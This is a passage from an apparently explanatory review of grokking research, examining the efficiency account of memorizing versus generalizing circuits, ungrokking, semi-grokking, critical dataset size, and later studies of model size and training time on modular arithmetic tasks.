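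A lookup table shows how large the overstatement can be. Suppose the table gives a logit of 1 to the right answer on training sums, a logit of 1 to a random wrong answer on all other sums, and 0 to every other answer. If 30% of the sums are in the training set, the projection attributes about 29% of the correct logit on the training sums to the trigonometric rule, although the table contains no such rule. A table with the right answers to all 12,769 sums passes the 95% check, because adding all 56 cosine vectors in equal amounts gives that same table, apart from a constant. The check can therefore exclude lookup tables only if the training set leaves out at least a few percent of the sums.

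These flaws matter little for the norm measurements, which use the projection only to confirm that the generalizing networks are as intended. They matter more when Varma's team follows both circuits inside one network. In one grokking run, training accuracy was perfect by step 200, when the norm was at its highest. From there to about step 1,500, the correct logits of both circuits rose while the norm fell. An error in the split would not undo this finding, because the two parts add up to the network's actual logit. The network was producing larger logits with smaller weights, possibly because training was removing parameters that contributed nothing. In the simulation, however, the norm each circuit needs to produce a given logit stays fixed throughout training.

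### Why the strength of weight decay should not matter

The critical dataset size is the value of D at which P_M(D) = P_G, where P_M is the cost of memorizing and P_G the cost of the rule. The strength of weight decay, α, does not appear in this equation. It also does not affect how the simulation divides the weight between its two tables, since a larger α shrinks both weights by the same factor. Varma and colleagues therefore predict that the critical dataset size is the same for any nonzero strength of weight decay, though the strength can still affect how long grokking takes.

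This prediction depends on an assumption that the one-more-example argument does not justify, namely that both circuits have the same scaling exponent. The paper's model simply uses one κ for both. Suppose instead that the exponents are κ_G and κ_M, and let w be the logit as a multiple of the one that defines P_G and P_M. The rule then needs a norm of w^(1/κ_G) × P_G, and memorizing needs w^(1/κ_M) × P_M(D). The two are equal when

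P_M(D) / P_G = w^(1/κ_G − 1/κ_M)

If the exponents are the same, the right side is 1 and w drops out. If they differ, the crossing depends on the size of the logits, so it would also depend on weight decay, because weaker decay allows larger logits. In the invented example above, with κ_G = 1.5 and κ_M = 1.2, doubling the logits would lower the critical size from 1,600 to 1,270.

An experiment could easily miss such a shift because logits grow slowly as weight decay weakens. In the simulation, dividing α by ten raises the logit at which the memorizing table on its own settles from about 7.4 to only 9.6. If the logits in the invented example grew by the same factor, the critical size would fall to about 1,470. The ungrokking experiments compare several strengths of weight decay, so they can rule out a large difference between the exponents more easily than a moderate one.

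A transformer may not have a single exponent. *The Asymmetric Maximum Margin Bias of Quasi-Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2022) points out that in networks with biases or residual connections (which carry signals past a layer), different parameters have to grow at different rates to scale the whole output evenly. For example, doubling all the weights quadruples a signal that passes through two weight matrices but multiplies a signal that passes through four by sixteen. The transformer in Varma's experiments has residual connections, so two circuits that rely on different routes through it could scale differently. Varma's team also failed to find a power law between norm and logits, which is another reason to doubt that a single exponent exists.

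The equal-logit curves could be used to test, without using exponents, whether the critical dataset size is independent of weight decay. For each logit size, one could read off the number of training examples at which memorizing starts to need more norm than the rule. Independence requires this number to be the same for every logit size.

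## Ungrokking: shrinking the training set of a network that already generalizes

If the rule needs less norm than memorizing only when the dataset is larger than some critical size, a network that has grokked should stop generalizing when it trains further on a dataset smaller than that. Varma and colleagues predicted this effect, which they call ungrokking, from the theory. They then tested for it by taking a network that generalizes, removing most of its training examples, and continuing to train it.

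### Why removing examples should undo the rule

Further training can change a network that computes the rule, even though it already gets all the remaining examples right. When few examples remain, memorizing them takes less norm than computing the rule, so the network can lower its total loss by switching to memorization. Grokking happens for the same reason, but there the rule takes less norm, and the network switches from memorization to the rule.

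If we swap the penalties in the simulation with two lookup tables, so that the generalizing table has a penalty of 2 and the memorizing table has a penalty of 1, the lowest total loss is about 0.35 with the generalizing table alone and about 0.10 with both tables. The lower loss is reached when the memorizing table has a weight of 7.8 and the generalizing table has a weight of 1.0. Both solutions get every training answer right, but the one that uses both tables gets every test answer wrong.

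The theory makes three predictions about this loss of generalization. First, test accuracy should drop sharply as the remaining training set shrinks past the critical size, because accuracy depends only on which circuit has the larger logits, even though their relative strength may change gradually. Second, removing examples should be enough to cause the loss, without adding new ones. Third, the accuracy at the end of training should not depend on the strength of weight decay, as long as it is above zero.

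### Seventy runs on modular addition

Varma's team first trained one-layer transformers on all 12,769 sums modulo 113 until they got every sum right. The team then continued training each network on a random subset of the sums, with the removed sums as the test set. The largest set of runs used seven subset sizes from 390 to 1,494 sums, each about 25% larger than the one before, with ten random seeds at each size.

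The networks had already trained on every test sum, so a perfect score at the start does not prove that they computed the rule, since a lookup table of all the sums would score the same. But under weight decay, a lookup table would be expected to lose the answers to removed sums, however large the remaining subset was. These networks still answered the removed sums correctly when the subset was large enough, so they were not relying on a lookup table alone.

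With the smallest subsets, test accuracy fell to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed at 100%. The drop comes at around 800 to 1,000 examples, or 6–8% of all sums, where some runs settled at a test accuracy of about 70%. A network starting from random weights needed about twice as many examples to reach that accuracy.

The theory does not predict the dataset size at which the drop should occur. On AXRP, Varma first said that the team could predict the exact size, but when Filan questioned this, Varma agreed that the theory does not give one. The norm measurements provide a rough check. Memorizing networks reached the norms of generalizing ones at roughly 500 to 1,000 examples, and the drop in the ungrokking runs occurs in about the same range. This agreement is encouraging, but the range is wide and the critical size varies between seeds.

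Varma and colleagues describe a sharp transition when they plot final accuracy against dataset size for several strengths of weight decay, but a smooth relationship in a plot based on the seventy runs. They suggest that the generalizing circuit overtakes the memorizing one on a steadily growing number of inputs, which would also explain the runs that end at 70%. The change is steep compared with the full range of 12,769 sums, but more gradual than the single jump in the simulation.

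In these networks, the ratio of the trigonometric part of the correct logit to the memorized remainder rose steadily with dataset size, as the theory predicts, but it rose over six orders of magnitude. If the norm needed for memorizing grows with the square root of the number of examples, as in the invented example of the last section, a scaling exponent of 1.2 gives an increase of only about 7.5 times between 390 and 1,494 examples. A million-fold increase would require an exponent above 1.8. The measured ratio may also be inflated, because the split tends to understate memorization, which is the denominator, and the ratio becomes very large as the denominator approaches zero. The rise is good evidence for the theory, but its size is hard to interpret.

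Training from random weights converges very slowly on small datasets. In every run, the ungrokked network ended with a lower training loss than a network trained from scratch. Ungrokking is therefore a better way to study the steady state, which is what the theory describes.

### What the weight-decay sweep can and cannot show

For modular addition, the curves of final accuracy against dataset size overlap almost perfectly at different strengths of weight decay, which confirms the third prediction. The overlap also makes it unlikely that the two circuits' scaling exponents differ greatly, though a moderate difference could still go unnoticed.

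The overlap does not show that weight decay causes ungrokking, because the curves would also overlap if weight decay had nothing to do with it. The speed of ungrokking is more informative, because the theory implies that weaker decay should make ungrokking slower without changing where it ends. Varma told Filan that he was "fairly sure" he remembered seeing this, but the team did not publish the result.

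A run without weight decay would be a more direct test. The network should keep the rule if the weight penalty is the only thing that favors memorizing a small dataset, so if it ungroks, something else must favor memorization. In the same 2024 interview, Filan proposed looking for ungrokking in networks that grok without weight decay. Varma agreed that the theory predicts it there, provided that training favors efficient circuits in some other sense, but the experiment was only a suggestion at that point.

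Varma's team repeated the procedure on nine other tasks, including other modular operations and the composition of permutations. After shrinking the training set, they trained each network for 100,000 steps. In many cases test accuracy fell below 100%, often to nearly zero. The transition was independent of weight decay for most tasks, but not all.

Varma and colleagues do not discuss the exceptions, which could have at least three causes:

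- The networks with weak weight decay may not have finished ungrokking. If weaker decay slows the process, a fixed limit of 100,000 steps would leave these networks with higher accuracy than the rest, and the difference would disappear with longer training.
- The two circuits may have different scaling exponents on these tasks. In that case the difference would remain however long the training lasted. It could also go the other way, with lower accuracy under weaker decay, if the memorizing circuit has the larger exponent.
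- The network may never have learned a rule, as with the cubic polynomial that Power and colleagues' network only memorized. A network trained on the full table of such a task would still score 100%, and would then forget the removed answers at any dataset size, faster under stronger decay.

Longer runs would be an easy test of the first explanation. To test the third, one could train the original network on most of the table instead of all of it, and check that it gets the held-out entries right before removing more from the training set.

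### How it differs from catastrophic forgetting

Networks often lose an old skill when they learn a new task, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) give a typical example in *When Data Falls Short*. They took a transformer that had grokked arithmetic modulo 113 and trained it on the same kind of problem modulo 107. It learned the new task quickly and almost immediately lost the old one.

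In that experiment, new examples pull the weights away from the old solution. Ungrokking adds no new examples and leaves the right answers to the remaining ones unchanged. The network also starts close to equilibrium, because a random subset pushes the weights in the same direction, on average, as the full dataset did, and weight decay already balances that push at the end of the first phase. The difference is that, with fewer examples to memorize, a memorized solution can now lower the total loss, including the weight decay penalty.

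Varma's team treats ungrokking as a special case of catastrophic forgetting. Their theory predicts a threshold in the number of remaining examples and a final accuracy that is the same at every strength of weight decay, neither of which follows from the general idea of catastrophic forgetting.

Filan asked about elastic weight consolidation, a method meant to prevent forgetting by slowing changes to the weights that mattered most for the old task. Varma replied that the theory does not directly explain why this should work. The method seems to depend on different skills being stored in different weights, and he saw no reason to expect that of the two circuits.

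The experiments by Singh and colleagues also show why it matters whether a network has to find the rule or only keep it. They put the critical data size at about 25% of all sums, because their networks did not grok from scratch with that much or less. For a modulus of 107, this is about 2,860 examples, several times the number at which Varma's networks lost the rule. They then trained a network on 20% of the sums, about 2,290, while also training it to match the outputs of a network that had grokked modulo 113. It generalized, whereas training from scratch on the same fraction failed even after 30,000 iterations. So the 25% limit applies to finding the rule in a limited time. The successful runs do not contradict the efficiency account's critical size, because 2,290 examples are probably well above it. But the account in its basic form does not explain the successful runs that used no weight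 decay.

### What rival explanations predict

Varma argued on AXRP that ungrokking counts against two other explanations of grokking. One is that the network groks when it finds a good internal representation of the numbers, such as their positions on circles. The other is that training moves at random among solutions that fit the data until it reaches one that generalizes. A network that already generalizes has found the representation or reached such a solution, so neither explanation accounts for why it would stop generalizing when the dataset shrinks.

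This argument works well against the simplest version of the first explanation. If grokking consists only of finding the right representation, the network should keep that representation once it has found it. A more developed version could allow the network to lose it. Varma and colleagues cite work by Liu and colleagues on an addition task in which the network generalizes when there are enough data to determine the right representation. With fewer data, many other representations fit equally well. This allows the network to change but doesn't explain why it would abandon a representation that works. A preference for solutions with a smaller norm would explain that, but the explanation would then rely on the main idea of the efficiency account.

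The argument against a random walk is weaker than Varma suggests. Removing examples increases the number of solutions that fit the remaining ones, and most of the additional solutions give wrong answers to the removed sums. A walk that continues after the removal would spend more of its time among these solutions, so it could produce ungrokking. The transition could even be fairly narrow if the proportion of solutions that get the removed sums wrong changes quickly with dataset size.

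Two other observations make a random walk unlikely here. The team computed every update from the entire training set, so no sampling noise could drive a walk. A random walk that could make the network abandon the rule should also sometimes do so on the original data. Shah wrote in reply to readers that this did not happen in the team's experiments, although they often trained for much longer than the network took to grok.

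*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proposes that a network gets stuck in a state with low accuracy, separated from the best state by a barrier in the loss, until noise carries it across. This could explain ungrokking if memorizing becomes the best state once the dataset is small. It would also fit the finding that the threshold depends on where the network starts, because a barrier can hold the network in either state. But the noise in this theory comes from training on random batches, which Varma's team did not use. The theory also builds on abrupt transitions that occur as the strength of weight decay changes, while the ungrokking threshold for addition does not change with weight decay.

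Several other explanations make no prediction about ungrokking. The kernel-regime account of Mohamadi and colleagues explains why a network needs time to find the rule, but not what happens to the rule afterward. Davies and colleagues could explain ungrokking by saying that the inductive biases of training favor memorization on small datasets, but their model does not predict when this should happen. Ungrokking is therefore strong evidence against the idea that grokking happens only because the rule takes time to find. It is also strong evidence that training favors different solutions at different dataset sizes, but weaker evidence that parameter norm is the reason.

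### Collapses on unchanged data

Some networks stop generalizing even when their training set doesn't shrink. *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (Prakash and Martin, 2025) trained a three-layer network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits for 10 million steps without weight decay. Test accuracy peaked after about a million steps and then fell to about 50%, while training accuracy stayed perfect. Prakash and Martin call this anti-grokking.

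The efficiency account does not explain this collapse but is consistent with it. Without weight decay, nothing penalizes a large norm, and the norm kept growing. A follow-up paper, *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (Prakash and Martin, 2026), reports that a small amount of weight decay largely prevented the drop, with accuracy slipping slightly from its peak and then staying level. In the collapsed networks, a few weights had become extremely large, and some first-layer patterns looked like particular digits.

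The follow-up also reports anti-grokking in a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, which is almost exactly Varma's set-up. The abstract describes a fall "back to chance", but average test accuracy fell only from 97% to 68%, and chance would be below 1%. The description of the run does not give the weight decay. If it was substantial, the result would be a serious problem for the efficiency account, since the rule should remain the more efficient solution on an unchanged dataset. The measurements suggest that it was weak or absent, because one measure of the size of the attention weights' outputs rose from around 2 to around 100, which is hard to reconcile with the strong decay in Varma's experiments.

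This transformer's internals also look different from what the efficiency account predicts for ungrokking. After the collapse, the rule's cosine pattern was still present in the logits. It had the same main frequencies as before, and its component at the strongest one was about seven times as large. In the weights that represent the numbers, however, these frequencies no longer stood out clearly from the rest. The rule seems to have been obscured by other signals as the weights grew, rather than to have shrunk because memorizing was more efficient.

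Accuracy can also collapse for other reasons. *To grok or not to grok* (2023) reports that networks trained on partly wrong labels lost accuracy after they had generalized. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* uses "ungrokking" differently, for a pattern in networks trained from scratch.

Li and Sreedhar (2026) report the closest parallel in language in *Natural Ungrokking*. They trained a small language model with 11.5 million parameters on web text and tested whether it matched pronouns to names, for example by continuing "Sue cried because" with "she" rather than "he". In one run it followed this rule for 94% of the test phrases by step 925 but for almost none by step 3,500, although the examples that support the rule were still in the data. When the training data was a corpus of simple children's stories, where such examples are much more common, the rule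 survived in all nine runs.

Li and Sreedhar then replaced the pronouns that supported the rule in the stories with the opposite ones, and the rule disappeared in all three runs. A second rule, the choice between "a" and "an", weakened steadily as they reversed more of its examples, and accuracy fell from 96% to zero. As in ungrokking, a network stops following a rule it has learned when the data support it too weakly. But the text's general tendency to use "he" replaced the pronoun rule, and that tendency is a broad pattern, not a set of memorized answers. The argument that memorizing becomes less efficient with every example therefore does not apply.

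Li and Sreedhar added supporting examples to the web text, making them up to three times as common as in the stories, but no run convincingly recovered the pronoun rule. In modular addition, by contrast, the efficiency account predicts that giving an ungrokked network its removed sums back makes the rule more efficient than memorization again, so the rule should eventually return. Varma and colleagues do not report this experiment. It would need to keep some sums hidden throughout, since a network that gets all 12,769 back could memorize them.

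## Semi-grokking: training at the size where the two circuits cost the same

Some ungrokking runs settled at a test accuracy of about 70%, so they only partly kept the rule. Varma and colleagues looked for the same partial result in networks that start from random weights. In this case, which they call semi-grokking, a network would memorize a training set near the critical size and then, after a long delay, get some but not all of the test sums right.

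### Why the theory allows it but does not require it

At the critical size, weight decay favors neither circuit. By the theorem from the simulation, one circuit then ends up with all the weight if the scaling exponent is above 2, and the two share it if the exponent is below 2. Filan compared this to investing, since increasing returns favor putting all the norm into one circuit and diminishing returns favor spreading it over both.

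If one circuit ends up fully replacing the other, the memorizing circuit might always be the one that remains because it forms first, or the outcome might depend on the random starting weights. In both cases each run would either grok or fail to grok, whereas a lasting mixture would require both circuits to remain in use.

Test accuracy is not always intermediate when the two circuits have equal weights. In the simulation with two lookup tables, if both tables had a P of 1, each would end up with a weight of about 4.6. On every test sum, the right answer and one wrong answer would each have a probability of 32%, so the slightest advantage for either table would push test accuracy to 0% or 100%. For a network to get 55% or 83% of the test sums right, the rule's confidence must also vary from sum to sum.

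Semi-grokking is therefore a weaker test of the theory than ungrokking. Finding it supports the idea of two competing circuits, but not finding it would not have refuted the theory.

### Three practical obstacles

Training on small datasets takes a very long time. Power and colleagues found that learning permutations took 40–50% longer for each 1% less data. At that rate, the network that Nanda and colleagues trained in about 10,000 epochs on 30% of all sums would need 4 to 15 million epochs on 12%. The increase may be even steeper, since Varma and colleagues describe it as faster than exponential. Their estimate of the critical size was also well below the smallest dataset on which anyone had demonstrated grokking.

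The critical size also varies from seed to seed, and the experimenter cannot know it before the run. In the invented example where the norm for memorizing grows with the square root of the number of examples, a rule that needs 10% more norm has a 21% larger critical size.

Finally, test accuracy changes sharply with the balance between the circuits. The table applies the theorem from the simulation to the same invented example and shows differences big enough to give one circuit twice the weight of the other.

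| Scaling exponent | Difference in norm | Increase in dataset size above the critical size |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 26% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 12% | 26% |
| 1.8 | 4% | 8% |

The closer the exponent is to 2, the narrower the range of dataset sizes in which the circuits are balanced. With an exponent of 1.8, variation between seeds could easily put a run outside this range.

Varma's team dealt with these obstacles by training many networks on datasets slightly larger than its estimate of the typical critical size. By chance, a few networks should have an unusually inefficient generalizing circuit or an unusually efficient memorizing one, making the two about equally efficient at that size. Varma told Filan that he expects semi-grokking to be very hard to observe in realistic settings. It requires two families of circuits with nothing in between, almost equal efficiency, and a generalizing circuit that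 training can find in time.

### Two hundred runs

The experiment used addition modulo 113, with 20 dataset sizes evenly spaced from 1,500 to 2,050 examples, or 12–16% of all sums. Ten seeds at each size gave 200 runs. Varma and colleagues report that at least six showed clear semi-grokking at the end of training, though they do not say what accuracy they counted as clear.

One of these runs ended with a test accuracy of 83%. The accuracy spiked several times before settling, and the training loss kept fluctuating within a fixed range. The team did not investigate either effect.

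Many other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs, or paused at several levels, before they generalized perfectly. Varma and colleagues call this "transient semi-grokking". They ran the experiment only on modular addition, but they regard the ungrokking results on nine other tasks as some evidence that semi-grokking would occur on those tasks too.

*Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* replicated semi-grokking over a range of about 1,000 examples, but its accuracy at each training-set size is an average over 11 seeds. Six runs at 100% and five at 0% would average about 55%, so an intermediate average does not show that any single network reached intermediate accuracy.

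*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) found hardly any such cases in a much smaller network, a transformer with 11,856 parameters trained on arithmetic with moduli up to 10. Test accuracy stayed at chance when the share of inputs used for training was below a threshold and was nearly perfect above it, with little in between for any one seed. It looks as if one circuit ends up with all the weight, but we can learn little from these runs about how two established circuits would share it. The longest runs had about 190,000 updates on 2,000 examples, and in the simple addition task that Ootani plotted, training accuracy was never far ahead of test accuracy, so there was little memorization for the rule to compete with.

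### Ten million epochs at 55%

Varma and colleagues examined one run in more detail, chosen because it showed the effect well. The network trained on 1,532 examples, 12% of all sums. After about 8 million epochs its test accuracy rose to around 55%, and it stayed there for another 10 million. At about 18 million epochs the parameter norm suddenly dropped and test accuracy rose to 100%. The test loss increased again at about 32 million epochs, and the team does not know why.

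This run also shows how much a claim about the minimum dataset size depends on how long the model trains. It generalized perfectly with less than half the 25% that Singh and colleagues gave as the minimum, but it took about 600 times as long as their longest runs.

Varma and colleagues suspect that the network learned a series of generalizing circuits, each more efficient than the last but slower to learn. In this account, the first was about as efficient as memorization, so the network split its weight between the two and accuracy stalled. Training later found a more efficient generalizing circuit, which displaced memorization because it could produce the same logits with smaller weights. Varma told Filan that this switching would not occur if gradient descent could always find the best circuit.

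*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) reports how versions of the rule differ between seeds. Most of its 151 networks used three to five main frequencies, spread roughly evenly over the possible values. The number of frequencies affects the loss by changing the gap between the scores of the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer. Suppose a network has a total weight of 5 to distribute over its cosines. If it puts all the weight on one frequency, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer scores 4.99. If it gives a weight of 1 to each of the five frequencies in the main network of Nanda and colleagues, the right answer still scores 5, but the best wrong answer scores only about 2.6.

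The comparison leaves out the norm needed for each additional frequency. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites a result that the maximum-margin solution uses every frequency, which would be 56 for a modulus of 113. It also shows that a number of frequencies proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough for a good margin. There may therefore be more efficient versions of the rule than those learned by networks that stop at three to five frequencies. No one has yet shown that the network trained on 1,532 examples learned a more efficient version when its norm dropped.

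Varma and colleagues guess that with more training, many of the semi-grokked networks would generalize fully, and many that had not generalized at all would at least semi-grok. If so, the count of six networks at middling accuracy could rise or fall, and possibly none would stay there permanently.

### Balanced, or just unfinished?

A skeptic could say that these networks are simply slow to grok and that their circuits are not balanced. The run with 1,532 examples would have looked like semi-grokking if the team had stopped it after 15 million epochs.

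Even in simpler models, you can't tell from a long plateau how training will end. Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai (2024), in *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability*, studied a linear classifier. In the limit of large datasets, it eventually generalizes perfectly if there are more than two training examples per input dimension, and never does if there are fewer. Just above this threshold, it can stay close to the overfitted solution for an arbitrarily long time before it generalizes, so for most of training it can look much the same as a classifier just below the threshold.

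The skeptic can make a better argument from the ungrokking experiment. Networks that had already learned the rule lost it only when their training sets were cut to about 1,000 examples or fewer. The semi-grokking runs all used at least 1,500 examples, enough that a network starting with the rule should be able to keep it. A network that stops at 83% has therefore probably not reached the best solution for its training set.

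But the plateau could be a real, temporary balance between the two circuits. Memorization may be evenly matched with the version of the rule that the network has found so far, while a better version is still forming. Varma's team proposes this explanation, which accounts for the sudden drop in norm better than a slow approach to a single solution does. The drop is not conclusive, however, because the norm could also fall if the same version of the rule finally displaced memorization.

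Tracking the frequencies during the plateau would help separate these explanations. If the network switches to a better circuit, the strengths of its frequencies should stay nearly constant for most of the ten million epochs and then change shortly before the norm drops, perhaps as a new frequency appears. If a single version of the rule is slowly taking over, the frequencies should stay the same while that version's share of the logits increases.

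The usual way of splitting the logits tends to understate memorization, so it would measure the rule's share poorly. But a new frequency should still be visible, because a lookup table would not make one of the 56 cosines stand out.

One could test whether semi-grokking can be permanent by taking a second network that already implements the rule and training it on the semi-grokked network's training set. If both networks end with the same middling test accuracy and the same total loss, including the weight penalty, the mixture is probably the steady state. If the second network stays at 100% with a lower total loss, the first is either stuck or has not finished training. The published runs do not include this comparison.

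### The critical size depends on where training starts

Varma and colleagues made a rougher comparison between the two experiments. One network that started from random weights needed about 2,000 examples to reach about 70% test accuracy, while ungrokking networks needed 800 to 1,000. If the critical size depended only on the task and the type of network, the two numbers should be about the same.

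The efficiency account can explain the gap if the two starting points lead to different circuits. An ungrokking network starts with a version of the rule it learned from all 12,769 sums. A network that starts from random weights with 2,000 examples may first learn a much less efficient version, which is as efficient as memorization only on a larger dataset.

In the invented square-root example, the random-start network's rule would need about 50% more norm to raise the critical size from 900 to 2,000. That is a large increase, given that generalizing networks trained on large datasets usually had norms between about 27 and 33. So either small datasets lead to much worse versions of the rule, or part of the gap exists because the random-start network had not finished training.

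The ungrokked networks' lower training losses also suggest that random starts end in worse solutions. Varma and colleagues conclude that their optimizer finds a better minimum from the generalizing start. The evidence would be stronger if they had said whether the training loss includes the weight penalty, because larger weights can also lower a network's cross-entropy.

*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* shows that the starting point can strongly affect training time in a much simpler network. With the same settings, a deep linear network reached the best solution in about 10 epochs from random weights but took about 5,500 when it started in a worse solution. It took more than 10,000 epochs from a still worse one and plateaued on the way. Batch noise ends the plateaus in this model, but the runs by Varma's team had no batch noise, so something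 else must have ended their plateaus.

Varma and colleagues call the critical size "an oversimplified concept" because each pair of circuits has its own critical size, and which pair a network finds depends on its starting weights and how training proceeds.

Runs with the same starting weights and the same data may still end differently. Ootani repeated 300 runs with a different number of processor threads, which changes only the order in which the computer adds numbers, and therefore the rounding. In 49 of the 300 pairs, only one run passed 70% test accuracy, although the overall success rate barely changed. Some of the runs that failed might have passed with more training.

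## How the threshold moves with model size and training time

In the efficiency account, the critical dataset size depends on the norms of two circuits, and those norms could depend on the network's size. Varma and colleagues used a hidden size of 128 for all their transformers, meaning that each network represents a symbol as a list of 128 numbers. Two later papers compare networks of many sizes. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, by Yufei Huang and colleagues, examines how the threshold shifts with size. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, by Yiding Song and Hanming Ye, measures how fast networks of each size memorize and generalize.

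### Smaller networks need more examples

Huang and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113, with seven hidden sizes from 32 to 64 and training sets of 2,000 to 4,000 examples. They ran 11 seeds for each combination and averaged the final test accuracy. Every network soon got all its training examples right. With a hidden size of 64, 3,000 examples were enough for nearly perfect test accuracy, but with a hidden size of 32 it took 4,000. At every hidden size, average accuracy was intermediate over a range of about 1,000 examples.

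They conclude that the critical dataset size falls as the network grows, and they put it at about 3,000 examples for a hidden size of 64. Varma's team defined the critical size differently, as the dataset size at which the two circuits are equally efficient. Average accuracy should be intermediate at this threshold, so the threshold should lie inside the 1,000-example range rather than at its upper end.

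Huang's team also did not measure efficiency. They inferred which circuit a network was using from its test accuracy, without splitting the logits or comparing norms at equal logits. The efficiency account doesn't predict the direction of the shift. The threshold rose in narrower networks, although having less room for stored answers might be expected to make memorizing less efficient and lower the threshold. If efficiency is the reason, the norm required for the rule must grow even faster than the norm required for memorizing as the network shrinks. Repeating the equal-logit measurements at two hidden sizes would test this.

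### Networks too small to memorize everything

Huang and colleagues measured how much a network can memorize by assigning random answers to all 12,769 sums, training the network on the whole table and counting how many answers it reproduced. This memorization capacity rises with hidden size and hardly varies between seeds. This capacity and the threshold together divide the combinations of network size and training-set size into four regimes.

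| Regime | Size of the training set | What the network does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grokking | Above the threshold, within capacity | Memorizes everything, then generalizes | Hidden size 64, 3,000 examples |
| Semi-grokking | Near the threshold, within capacity | Memorizes everything, then partly generalizes | Hidden size 32, 3,000 examples |
| "Ungrokking" | Below the threshold, within capacity | Memorizes everything and does not generalize | Hidden size 32, 2,600 examples |
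| Progression | Above capacity | Memorizes some examples, then improves on training and test examples together | Hidden size 8, 3,000 examples |

The "ungrokking" networks start from random weights, so they have no rule to lose and simply go on memorizing.

Progression can look like grokking on a plot of test accuracy, but it has a different cause. The network cannot store all the answers, so its training loss stays high, and the cross-entropy alone is enough to push it toward the rule. With 3,000 training examples, the parameter norm rose when networks with a hidden size of 8 generalized and fell when networks with a hidden size of 64 did. The efficiency account predicts the fall in the larger networks, though the fall doesn't show how much norm each circuit needs by itself. *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking* (2026) points out that most analyses of grokking leave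 out this regime because they consider only networks that can always fit their training data.

The four regimes also imply that a larger network can generalize worse. When examples are scarce, test accuracy should first improve with size, then fall once the network can memorize everything, and then recover when the threshold drops below the number of examples. This is a form of double descent. Huang's team tested hidden sizes from 4 to 100. With 2,600 examples, test accuracy was zero at hidden sizes between 24 and 40 and higher at smaller and larger sizes. With 3,000, accuracy only dipped, and with 4,000 or more, it rose steadily with size. The team also changed the task to (a + b)² modulo 113, which makes the rule harder but should leave the memorization capacity the same. As they had predicted, the dip at 3,000 examples deepened, and accuracy fell to zero at a hidden size of 24.

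So the ability to memorize seems to hold the rule back. Memorizing may be more efficient than the rule for these networks, in which case the rule would never take over. Or memorizing may only delay the rule by removing most of the training loss that would otherwise strengthen it, as in the simulation with two lookup tables. The rule would then still take over with enough training.

Another experiment by Huang's team is harder to explain by efficiency. The team mixed 3,000 addition problems with 3,000 to 6,000 subtraction problems that had random answers. Networks had to be about 1,570 times larger than before to generalize well on addition, and the number of subtraction problems made little difference. In the basic theory, the squared norms of separate circuits add. If each memorized example adds 1/16 to the squared norm, as in the invented square-root example, memorizing the subtraction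 answers leaves the critical size for addition at 1,600. The result therefore suggests that the circuits interfere with each other. Smaller networks generalized when the team gave the two tasks separate parameters, which supports this explanation.

### Time to memorize and time to generalize

Song and Ye studied how large a network must be before it memorizes first and generalizes later. They trained two-layer transformers on modular division for ten primes from 97 to 139, with half of all pairs as training data, ten seeds per setting and at most 5,000 epochs. For each network size they measured two times:

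- The memorization time is the number of epochs until the network gets 99% of a training set with random labels right.
- The generalization time is the number of epochs until it gets 99% of the unseen division problems right.

They measure both the training set and the network's capacity in bits. When the prime is 113, their networks choose among 115 symbols, so storing one arbitrary answer takes log₂ 115 = 6.8 bits, and storing the answers to all 6,328 training examples takes about 43,300 bits. In separate runs on random labels, capacity grew by 0.785 bits per additional parameter. At that rate, a network needs about 55,000 parameters to memorize the training set. The smallest networks that got nearly everything right, including the test problems, were slightly smaller than this, which suggests that they learned a solution more compact than a table of answers.

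The memorization time depends mainly on f, the fraction of its capacity that a network needs for the data:

memorization time ≈ 12.1 × e^(11.1 f) epochs

Larger networks memorize a given dataset much faster. A network that needs a tenth of its capacity to memorize the data does so in about 37 epochs, while one that needs half takes about 3,100. Larger networks also generalize faster, but the gain is smaller over most of the range. Generalization time is roughly proportional to 1/P^1.11, where P is the number of parameters.

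Which of the two times is shorter therefore depends on the network's size. To make predictions, Song and Ye refitted the memorization law using only networks that need at least 22% of their capacity, which changed the fitted values from 12.1 and 11.1 to 2.94 and 15.5. According to these fits, with a prime of 113, a network of 100,000 parameters generalizes in about 270 epochs but would need about 15,000 epochs to memorize random labels. A network of 250,000 parameters generalizes in 97 epochs and would memorize random labels in 90. Small networks did generalize without a delay, even when they had more than enough capacity to memorize the data.

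The size at which the measured times cross tracks the smallest size at which all ten seeds show a delay, with a rank correlation of 0.988 across the ten primes. The crossing size also adds information that neither the prime nor the capacity provides. However, it is typically 48% too high. This may be because real division problems are easier to memorize than random ones, so networks start to memorize first at a smaller size than the one estimated from the random-label runs.

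These experiments test the efficiency account's third condition, that the generalizing circuit is slower to learn. They support it, but they also show that the task does not fix the order in which the circuits are learned. A small enough network learns the rule first and generalizes without delay, as in the simulation run where both tables start equal. The experiments do not test the second condition, because Song and Ye did not compare the norms of the two circuits. Their training set contained half of all pairs, which was probably far above the critical dataset size.

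Song and Ye count any positive delay between 99% training accuracy and 98% test accuracy as grokking, which is a looser definition than other studies use. With a prime of 107, the shortest delay in ten runs was zero epochs at a hidden size of 62 and one epoch at 64. Their scoring also makes memorization look late, because they measured training accuracy during each epoch, while dropout was randomly switching off parts of the network, but measured test accuracy afterward with dropout off. When they scored the random-label networks without dropout at the end of each epoch, the memorization times were 2 to 14 times shorter, so the crossing would come at a smaller network size with that scoring.

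Some of the correlation also arises because Song and Ye measure the generalization time and the delay from the same accuracy curve, as they acknowledge. Repeating the study with addition and multiplication gave only six usable comparisons for each, including one from division. The crossing did not clearly improve on a prediction from the prime and the task alone in either case.

### A prime beyond which the delay should disappear

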